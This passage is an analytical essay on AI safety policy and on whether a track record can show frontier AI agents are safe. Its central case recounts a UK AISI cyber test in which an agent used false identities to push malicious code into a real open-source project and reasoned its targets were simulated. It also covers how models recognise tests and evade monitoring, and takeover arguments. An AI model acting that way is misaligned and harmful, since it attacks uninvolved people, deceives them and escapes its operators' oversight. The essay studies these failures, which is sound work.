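*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release, much like the ones doctors use for drugs. Public collections already exist, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They rely heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a suicide than a gradual loss of friends. Like reports of drug reactions, they cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

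Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", including deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. An accompanying voluntary code gives companies up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health. The Act also sets deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but these don't normally apply to general chatbots. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can ask a company to withdraw or recall a model.

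American state laws concentrate on more extreme events. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and harm from catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 gives developers 72 hours. Neither law would normally cover a chatbot that flatters people or worsens a delusion.

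Another California law, on companion chatbots, comes closer. From July 2027 it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But that number could rise because more users were in danger, because the chatbot got better at recognising danger, or because more people used it.

A duty to report an incident also does little good until someone connects the harm with the model. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and relate their outcomes to model releases and updates. Researchers would need each person's health records, a record of which versions they used and when, and a comparison group. The Danish team had the health records, but OpenAI has the information about versions.

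## Frontier AI agents in 2026: general, changing and able to recognise tests

The flattering version of GPT-4o could only talk to people. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run programs, send messages and change files over many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, an agent attacked people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running the test to measure how well such agents could break into computers.

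### A test that reached real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which AISI asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI tested seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

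In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, partly because its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. It then tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by unrelated developers, apparently expecting a machine in the test network to download it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that the model posed as a human in emails to the developers, then used a second false identity to vouch for the code. An outside developer tried some of the model's code in isolation and warned the project's developers. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

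AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It had also allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring produced an alert on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

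The faulty instructions only partly explain this, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

### What the replays found

Anthropic and AISI each replayed the worst run many times, with simulated responses in place of the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

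For AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started their replays just before the model submitted the malicious code. In a long task, software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and they added to that summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When allowed to carry on working, however, it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 statements. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three in 25.

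The two sets of results are fairly consistent. A warning worked best before the model had committed to the attack, and AISI's warnings came after that point.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that let the model finish, but they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

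To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI wrote 100 other simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
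| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but it means less for GPT-5.5, because a model that stops when it cannot get an account may go further when it can. OpenAI's more capable later models did go further. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own replays, too, newer models began the attack at most 13% of the time.

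### No tried range

Waymo can list the streets where its taxis have driven, but nobody can list all the conditions in which a frontier model is used, because people give it almost any task they can describe in words. The conditions also include the tools it has, the accounts it can use, the wording of its instructions and whatever happened earlier in the task. Twenty such features, each either present or absent, would make 2^20, or about a million, combinations. AISI's 100 scenarios would cover about one in 10,000 of them.

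Testers of any complicated machine face this problem, and they usually deal with it by assuming that similar conditions produce similar behaviour. That assumption looks unsafe for agents, because changing a few lines of earlier reasoning in the replays prevented most of the attacks, and testers have no theory for predicting which other small differences matter as much.

An agent can also take itself outside the range its operators had in mind. Engineers moved the Ariane software to a new setting, but nobody had done that with Mythos 5. AISI gave the model an internet connection for one purpose, and it used the connection for a different one. Instructions also did little to restrain the model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the route those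 instructions had ruled out.

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that general-purpose AI brings a "curse of flexibility" and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. In his view, safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and their organisation, and nobody can build it into a model alone. The AISI incident supports this, since the same model could not have reached the developers without an internet connection. But "oxymoron" seems too strong. A company can put a general model inside a narrow system, such as one that can only read and sort invoices, and that system has a fairly clear operating envelope whatever else the model could do.

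Developers also try to limit the conditions in which the general model operates, mostly by controlling who uses it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations invited to Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Everyone else gets Fable 5, a sibling model with built-in classifiers. This is a reasonable defence against malicious users, but it does less to stop a model from overstepping while working for a well-meaning user. The invited users also have the fewest filters and are the most likely to give the model powerful tools.

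Limits on what the model can reach look more dependable. Anthropic believes Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Removing internet access works regardless of what the model has learned, whereas Waymo's freeway limit failed when the cars did not recognise a closure.

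Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a limit on ability itself. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree how far their models may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

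(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of text.

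Kaplan's objections are serious. Boiler inspectors could rely on a pressure limit because pressure bursts boilers, whereas perplexity is only loosely related to what an agent will do. A crude limit could still be useful if it made companies stay at one level long enough to collect a record before moving to the next, as regulators do with a new aircraft fleet. However, no measure of ability would show how a model behaves within the limit.

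### When the model recognises the test

Unlike bacteria, language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

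Later figures come from what models write while working, signals inside them and their answers to questions afterwards. The table's 2025 figure is from the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure for Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, is from Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, and the rest are from Järviniemi and colleagues.

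| Model | Sign of recognition | Share of test runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | wrote that it might be in a test | about 13% |
| Mythos Preview | internal signals of suspicion, with nothing written | about 29% |
| Mythos 5 | wrote that this might be a test of alignment | 2% |
| Mythos 5, asked afterwards | identified a test of alignment | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | wrote that its tools' results were fabricated | 24% |
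| GPT-6 Astra | wrote that its tools' results were fabricated | 89% |

The rows measure different things, so they do not show a trend. However, they suggest that counting a model's written remarks can greatly understate its ability to recognise tests. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned an alignment test while working but could often identify one when asked.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, which is why it matters. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues altered the references to evaluation in models' reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

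The effect on a clean record is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate p in the others. Only n(1 − a) of n clean runs then carry any information about p, and the rule of three becomes

p < 3/(n(1 − a))

Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, which would ordinarily put its failure rate below 1%. If it had recognised 90% of the runs as tests, the upper limit would be 10%, and if it had recognised all of them, there would be no limit. Even the 1% limit is optimistic, because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times each. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be 3% even if the model had recognised none of the tests.

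Nobody knows *a* for Opus 5.5, which is why AISI and Anthropic interpret the improvement differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the training, because they found that the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Both explanations may be partly right. Repeating the same test would not settle the question, just as it would not have for Volkswagen's cars.

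Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes its targets are fake may attack them because it expects to hurt no one, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated, and OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal coding traffic, which was real work. Because models can also believe this during real work, the belief is a poor excuse for what they do in a test.

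Tests can also miss a weakness because they don't cover the situations where it appears. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. Anthropic's tests also covered many other kinds of behaviour. Even so, its general rating of "comparable" did not reveal this weakness.

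### Every copy has the same fault

A company can run one model version in thousands of places at once, and every copy has the same weights. This makes counting easier because the copies are one unit, but it also means that they can fail at the same time.

Suppose a version does ten million tasks a day and fails in one of every 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, there are about 100 a day and somebody notices within hours. Now suppose the average is the same, but the failures come from a fault that appears only when many copies receive the same unusual input, such as a misleading page on a popular website. The version might then fail 10,000 times on one day in a hundred and never on the others, which would give it a 74% chance of getting through its first month without a failure.

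Agents can also affect one another. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 overstepped were therefore not independent trials.

Most individual failures are small. A wrong answer wastes someone's time, and a deleted file may have a backup. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Mythos Preview attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of cases when Anthropic tested for them.

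Developers themselves list much larger harms. Anthropic describes a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has thresholds for models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, and it treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. The attempted attack in July falls between a deleted file and these harms in scale. One malicious change to a widely used program can reach everybody who installs it, whereas an anaesthetist's mistake harms one patient.

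A better-behaved model can therefore be more dangerous. In a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model so far and also likely posed its "greatest alignment-related risk". Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the harm per failure. If a new model fails a tenth as often but each failure does a hundred times the damage, because people trust it with more, the expected harm is ten times as great, even though a count of failures would show an improvement.

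### Most use is ordinary and closely watched

The record of everyday use still has some value. Most people ask a model a question, read the answer and decide what to do with it. A programmer can look over a change before accepting it. In such cases, people learn of errors quickly and the damage is usually small, as when a refrigerator stops cooling.

Serious misbehaviour also seems rare so far. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and no such action in 112 of its 122 runs. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

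Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest search. After three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and a fourth that came to light later, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for others. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search, which did not cover AISI's test, found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

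Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million records scanned understates the failure rate. The records included training exercises, logs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and a model with no outside connection could not attack anyone. The search could also have missed cases, since an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a batch with internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

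The record is strongest for the most common uses of these models. Millions of harmless answers about recipes and spreadsheets are good evidence that the next such answer will be harmless, but very weak evidence about how an agent will behave when left alone for three days with a network connection. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a critique questioning how much Anthropic's alignment assessments can show, though the critic also thought models at the level of Mythos Preview were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. That judgement was probably fair in 2026, but it rests on what the models could not yet do, so it gets weaker as they improve.

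### Deciding whether to release a model

Since the record cannot settle the matter, developers also argue before release that their models are safe. Most large developers have a safety framework, their own rules for which tests and safeguards a more capable model needs. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its framework. The August report bases its argument on numbered claims, one of which is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes a severe, hidden and pervasive fault unlikely in the current ones.

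This is the argument from design stability that Downer found in aviation, and it has some force because the models are trained by a common method. But the drop from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, if real, shows how much behaviour can change between two versions with almost the same name, and it could presumably change in the other direction too. The report also bases a claim on testing, and one of its listed limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

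Time also limits what a review can find before use. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring. This approach suits faults that are visible as they happen, provided the monitor can recognise them.

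A document that gathers such arguments is called a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. This definition is hard to apply to a model with no particular use.

Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers borrowed the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release and amount to showing that testers could not find a problem. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards from the start and keep revising the case until the system is retired. Otherwise the case can become "paper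 safety", a way of approving what a company has already decided to do.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence.

They are right about the weakness, but their remedy is harder to apply to AI than they acknowledge. An aircraft engineer can explain why a third hydraulic line lowers a risk, and others can check whether the explanation is right, but AI developers often cannot explain why a change in training altered a model's behaviour. Some early decisions need little theory, though. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing what a model learns in training to limit its knowledge of dangerous weapons, and a developer can also decide at the start which tools an agent will never have.

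Outside testers can catch what a company misses or would rather not see. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with its classifiers off, before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more unsanctioned attacks by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is reviewing AISI's own incident. But companies can choose not to take part. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the successor to Mythos 5 without first giving it to AISI, something the company had not done before. AISI's reassuring figure for Mythos 5.1 appeared only after the release.

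Developers sometimes hold a model back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (28 September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

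OpenAI gave up a launch because of that decision, so its tests did affect what it released. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a failure is also more informative than a pass, because recognising the test can hide a fault but cannot produce one. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was harder to judge. If a model passes tests that its predecessor failed, the pass alone cannot show whether further training removed the deception or made the model better at spotting the tests.

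## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the older technologies fully met all six conditions for learning from a track record, and frontier AI agents fully meet none of the six. The table rates each case as it stood when its main harm or failure occurred, before anyone had found a remedy. A technology counts as reversible if the harm stops when people stop using it, even though deaths can't be undone. A failure counts as small if it harms at most a few people, and as partly small if it can kill a crowd but not cripple a country.

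| Case | Bounded envelope | Stable units | Fast, visible feedback | Reversible | Small failures | Passive object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaults and bridges | partly | partly | partly | met | partly | met |
| Anaesthesia | met | met | partly | partly | met | partly |
| Steam boilers | not met | not met | partly | met | partly | met |
| Medicines with delayed harm | partly | partly | not met | not met | met | met |
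| Jet airliners | met | partly | met | met | partly | met |
| Penicillin | met | met | partly | partly | met | not met |
| CFCs | partly | met | not met | not met | met | met |
| Driverless taxis | partly | partly | met | met | met | met |
| GPT-4o update | not met | not met | partly | partly | met | partly |
| Frontier agents | not met | not met | partly | partly | partly | not met |

Several of these marks are open to argument:

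- **Envelope.** Masons mostly kept to tried proportions, while the engineers at Quebec did not, so their shared row gets "partly". CFCs get the same mark because refrigerators ran under familiar conditions but the gas went on to the stratosphere.
- **Units.** "Partly" is harsh for airliners, since thousands of 737s really were alike, but the MAX had a new part that could push the nose down. Among the medicines, DES tablets were uniform and herbs were not.
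- **Feedback.** Six cases get "partly", mostly because people saw some failures at once but missed their approach or their slower effects.
- **Small failures.** The mark for frontier agents describes what has happened so far. If the worst harms that developers plan for are possible, it should be "not met".
- **Passivity.** The Comet's test cabin changed under test, but metal that resists fatigue better after high pressure is not evolving, learning or recognising a test. GPT-4o did not learn from users between updates, but OpenAI trained the next version on their ratings.

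### Which gaps came before the harm

Most of the large harms came after a good record, which people misread because one of the conditions had failed. The designers of the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges went beyond the range tested by earlier bridges, and boiler operators went beyond the tested range whenever they overloaded a safety valve. Boeing relied on the flight record of older 737s after adding software those aircraft never had. Birthwort, DES, halothane and CFCs caused harm too slowly or too far away for users to connect it with the product. Once resistant bacteria had spread, penicillin's past cures were a poor guide to whether it would cure the next patient.

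When harm was hard to reverse or failures were large, this seldom misled anyone about the risk, but it made the mistake more harmful. Harm continued after people gave up the Belgian herbs and phased out CFCs. Small failures can even help hide a harm, as they did with CFCs.

Some failures happened even though the conditions for learning were good. Hannah Greener's doctor barely monitored her, and nobody caught the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet. The six conditions make it possible to learn from experience, but people still have to check for problems and act on what they find.

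### Whether any condition was necessary

Most of the conditions were missing in at least one case that still turned out well. The Forth Bridge went beyond what had been tried before, and it stood. Explosions per mile travelled on western riverboats fell by about four-fifths while mechanics were still building boilers of very uneven quality. Airlines learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people. Penicillin still works against group A streptococcus, even though the bacterium can evolve.

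Feedback comes closest to being a necessary condition. In all of the cases, people dealt only with harms they could see or predict. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows that theory can take the place of experience by predicting harms people can't yet see. Theory gave the first warning in only one of the seven historical cases, that of CFCs.

Institutions made up for some missing conditions much better than for others. Inspectors and the boiler code limited pressure and made boilers more alike. Pooled hospital records and drug reporting schemes gave doctors feedback that they could not have got from their own patients alone. People can often agree to create conditions like these, because the conditions depend on how people build, use and record a technology. But no agreement could stop staphylococci from evolving or remove chlorine from the stratosphere. Mary Barber's restrictions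 and the Montreal Protocol reduced the cause of the harm, but both came after the harm had begun.

### How far ten chosen cases can be trusted

Ten cases are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions. With three possible marks for each condition, there are 3^6, or 729, possible rows, and the table has ten.

Feedback looks like the most important condition, but the evidence for this is weak. The two cases without useful feedback, the medicines and CFCs, both did serious harm. With a 5% cutoff, even a randomly chosen pair like this would be compatible with as many as 78% of technologies without useful feedback being harmless, because the chance of both doing harm would then be 0.22², or about 5%. These two cases were also not chosen at random, since they are well known because of the damage they did.

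Hindsight makes the marks look more certain than they were. An assessor of household refrigerators in 1970 would probably have given CFCs full marks. Some of those marks would have been wrong because nobody had thought to look for the harm. A more careful assessor would have written "unknown" under feedback until somebody had followed the effects for long enough. By that standard, several of the marks for AI should also be "unknown", including those based on whether chatbots gradually make people dependent.

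Another problem is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a practice only by the examples that lasted. Suppose masons built 50 churches to a sound design and 50 to an unsound one, and 10% of the sound churches and 80% of the unsound ones later fell. A visitor today would see 45 sound churches and 10 unsound ones, but none of the 45 that collapsed. The visitor might then copy one of the unsound churches.

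Famous disasters distort the sample in the other direction. Engineers have written far more about Tacoma Narrows than about the many suspension bridges that never moved enough to worry anyone. The cases therefore leave out both forgotten failures and uneventful successes, and there is no good way to tell which omission matters more.

A technology's safety record also has to include the people harmed before it became safe. Steamboat explosions killed thousands of people before the law of 1852, and thalidomide injured thousands of babies. Counting a technology as a success because it became safe in the end is too generous, since nearly any technology that people keep using and repairing will look better after a century.

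### What earlier writers add

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought people should accept small dangers to avoid larger ones, and he opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until someone has solved the problems it will create. Waiting also harms people, because they go on living with dangers that the new technology would have removed. CFCs, for example, replaced gases that had killed people at home.

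Wildavsky's answer to unforeseen dangers was resilience, the ability to cope with a surprise and recover from it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains that he believed efforts to prevent every expected risk often weaken this ability. His approach needs errors to be small and somebody to notice them. CFCs also show how it can fail, because nobody noticed the error for 44 years.

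Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse were more cautious in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), which examined American policy on toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and global warming. They recommended that regulators start with precautions strict enough to make an early mistake survivable, investigate the most important uncertainties instead of waiting for accidents, and adjust the precautions as they learn. The 1976 American rules for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, worked roughly this way. They banned some experiments and required special containment for others, and officials relaxed the rules as the feared dangers came to look less likely. This approach can limit the size of the first failures, so people don't have to wait and see whether they are small.

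Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, goes further and treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He adapted the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into sixteen conditions. Some match the six here. He wants people to monitor the experiment, contain its risks, be able to stop it, and reverse any harm or compensate for it. He intends the list as a framework for argument, and a stronger moral reason can override any of its conditions.

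One of his additions is gradual scaling, meant to avoid large harms and improve learning. How gradual it has to be depends on how slowly the harm appears. Suppose a product injures people after five years and its number of users doubles every year. When the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people are using it. If the number doubled every five years instead, only twice as many would be. A company that pauses for a month before each expansion may therefore have time to notice that its model flatters users, but not that they are becoming dependent on it, which takes much longer to appear.

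He also considers who agreed to take part. Individual informed consent works poorly here, because it would give every affected person a veto and the information they would need may not exist yet. He asks instead that the people affected be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. These conditions don't make a failure less likely, but they matter for deciding who should bear the risk while others learn. The software developers whom Mythos 5 attacked in July had not agreed to take part in a test.

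Van de Poel has no condition like stable units or a passive object, and one of his requirements conflicts with stability. He wants the experiment to stay flexible so that people can change the technology as they learn, but each change makes the earlier record less relevant. Waymo and OpenAI face this conflict every time they fix a fault with an update.

He also points out that engineers have more than fifty years of experience running nuclear reactors but almost none storing waste for up to 10,000 years, so nuclear power is experimental in its waste storage but not in its reactors. This counts against the table above, which combines different kinds of harm in one mark. For anaesthesia, the "partly" for feedback combines very good feedback on breathing with very poor feedback on the liver. Marking each kind of harm separately would be more accurate, but would make the table several times as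 long.

### Whether experience can replace theory for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can manage AI much as they managed earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because people need time to turn new methods into products and reorganise their work around them. Their main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

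Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. They consider alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, only one of many defences, and write that resilience "must become central".

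This position relies on failures being small enough that people can notice them and recover while AI spreads. The July incident gives it some support, since an outside developer spotted the danger and a maintainer refused the malicious code, and neither needed to know why Mythos 5 had attacked. The argument that AI will spread slowly is less secure, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users less than two and a half years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot questions is a much shallower change than rebuilding a hospital around one. But even if adoption is slow on average across the economy, a few organisations could still endanger people by giving powerful agents extensive access early.

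A second group of researchers thinks that tests and experience will not be enough without a theory of how training works. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while working out their answers in different ways. If the true answer is also the polite one in every training example, a network that has learned to be truthful will get the same score as one that has learned to be polite. The two will answer differently only when a user asks a question whose true answer is unwelcome.

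Training may even favour the wrong network for a while when the right one fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this argument from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. In Bayesian inference, which weighs possible solutions by how well they explain the data, each solution has a cost after n examples of roughly

ℓn + λ ln n

Here ℓ is the solution's average error per example and λ measures its complexity. The inference favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose a simple, wrong solution makes 0.01 more error per example than the right one, but the right one's λ is higher by 10. The right solution becomes the cheaper one when

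0.01n > 10 ln n

which happens at about 9,100 examples. With 5,000 examples, the wrong solution is still far ahead. Developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so applying this result to real models is a hypothesis, though experiments on small networks have found it a useful guide.

The argument relies on AI having no bounded operating envelope. If people used a model only under conditions like those in its training and tests, a hidden difference between two networks would rarely matter. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also write that the history of powerful and dangerous technologies gives no reason to expect a shallow, empirical understanding to be safe. The historical cases support this only in part. Anaesthetists and boiler inspectors managed without a full theory. The long bridges and CFCs fit the claim much better, because their dangers lay outside anything people had already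 tried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that resilience or better experiments will be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them. In their view, if the first trial of an AI strong enough to do so goes badly, there will be no second attempt. In terms of the rule of three, n is zero for the systems that matter most, however many tests weaker ones have passed. The argument depends on the absence of two conditions, reversibility and small failures. It is stronger if the AI is also adaptive and behaves well only while it is weak.

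Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn beforehand from systems that cannot take over. Researchers can use these systems to build small examples of alignment failures, try to understand how a network works internally, and study how a model might deceive its developers. AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack are a recent example of such work.

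Christiano's argument relies on feedback from weaker systems, and on stronger systems being similar enough for the lessons to carry over. He was more worried that people might not use the lessons. A company can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so its failures may not force it to solve the problem in time.

Christiano is therefore not claiming in his reply that trial and error will be enough. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and thought no single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they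 can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a company whose model has been stolen can no longer slow development by itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker systems cannot include a real opportunity to take over, but developers can still learn from those tests, just as engineers can learn from an aircraft's first months of service. How much developers can learn depends on how much each new model differs from the last and how long they study one before building the next. At the pace Christiano describes, they would have very little time to study each model.

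### Domesticated plants and animals

People bred dogs, cattle and wheat for thousands of years without a theory of genetics, even though living things change in response to breeding. This looks like a counterexample to the worry about adaptive objects.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. Natural selection favoured whatever led people to reproduce, yet people invented contraception. A reply to their book, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, argues that training an AI is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection, because developers choose the text a model learns from, much as a breeder controls an animal's surroundings. Christiano made a similar comparison in 2022. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the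 present range of human ability, though he expected the method to stop working at some point far beyond that range.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that animals can be bred for temperament. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact. Some of the foxes also developed floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for.

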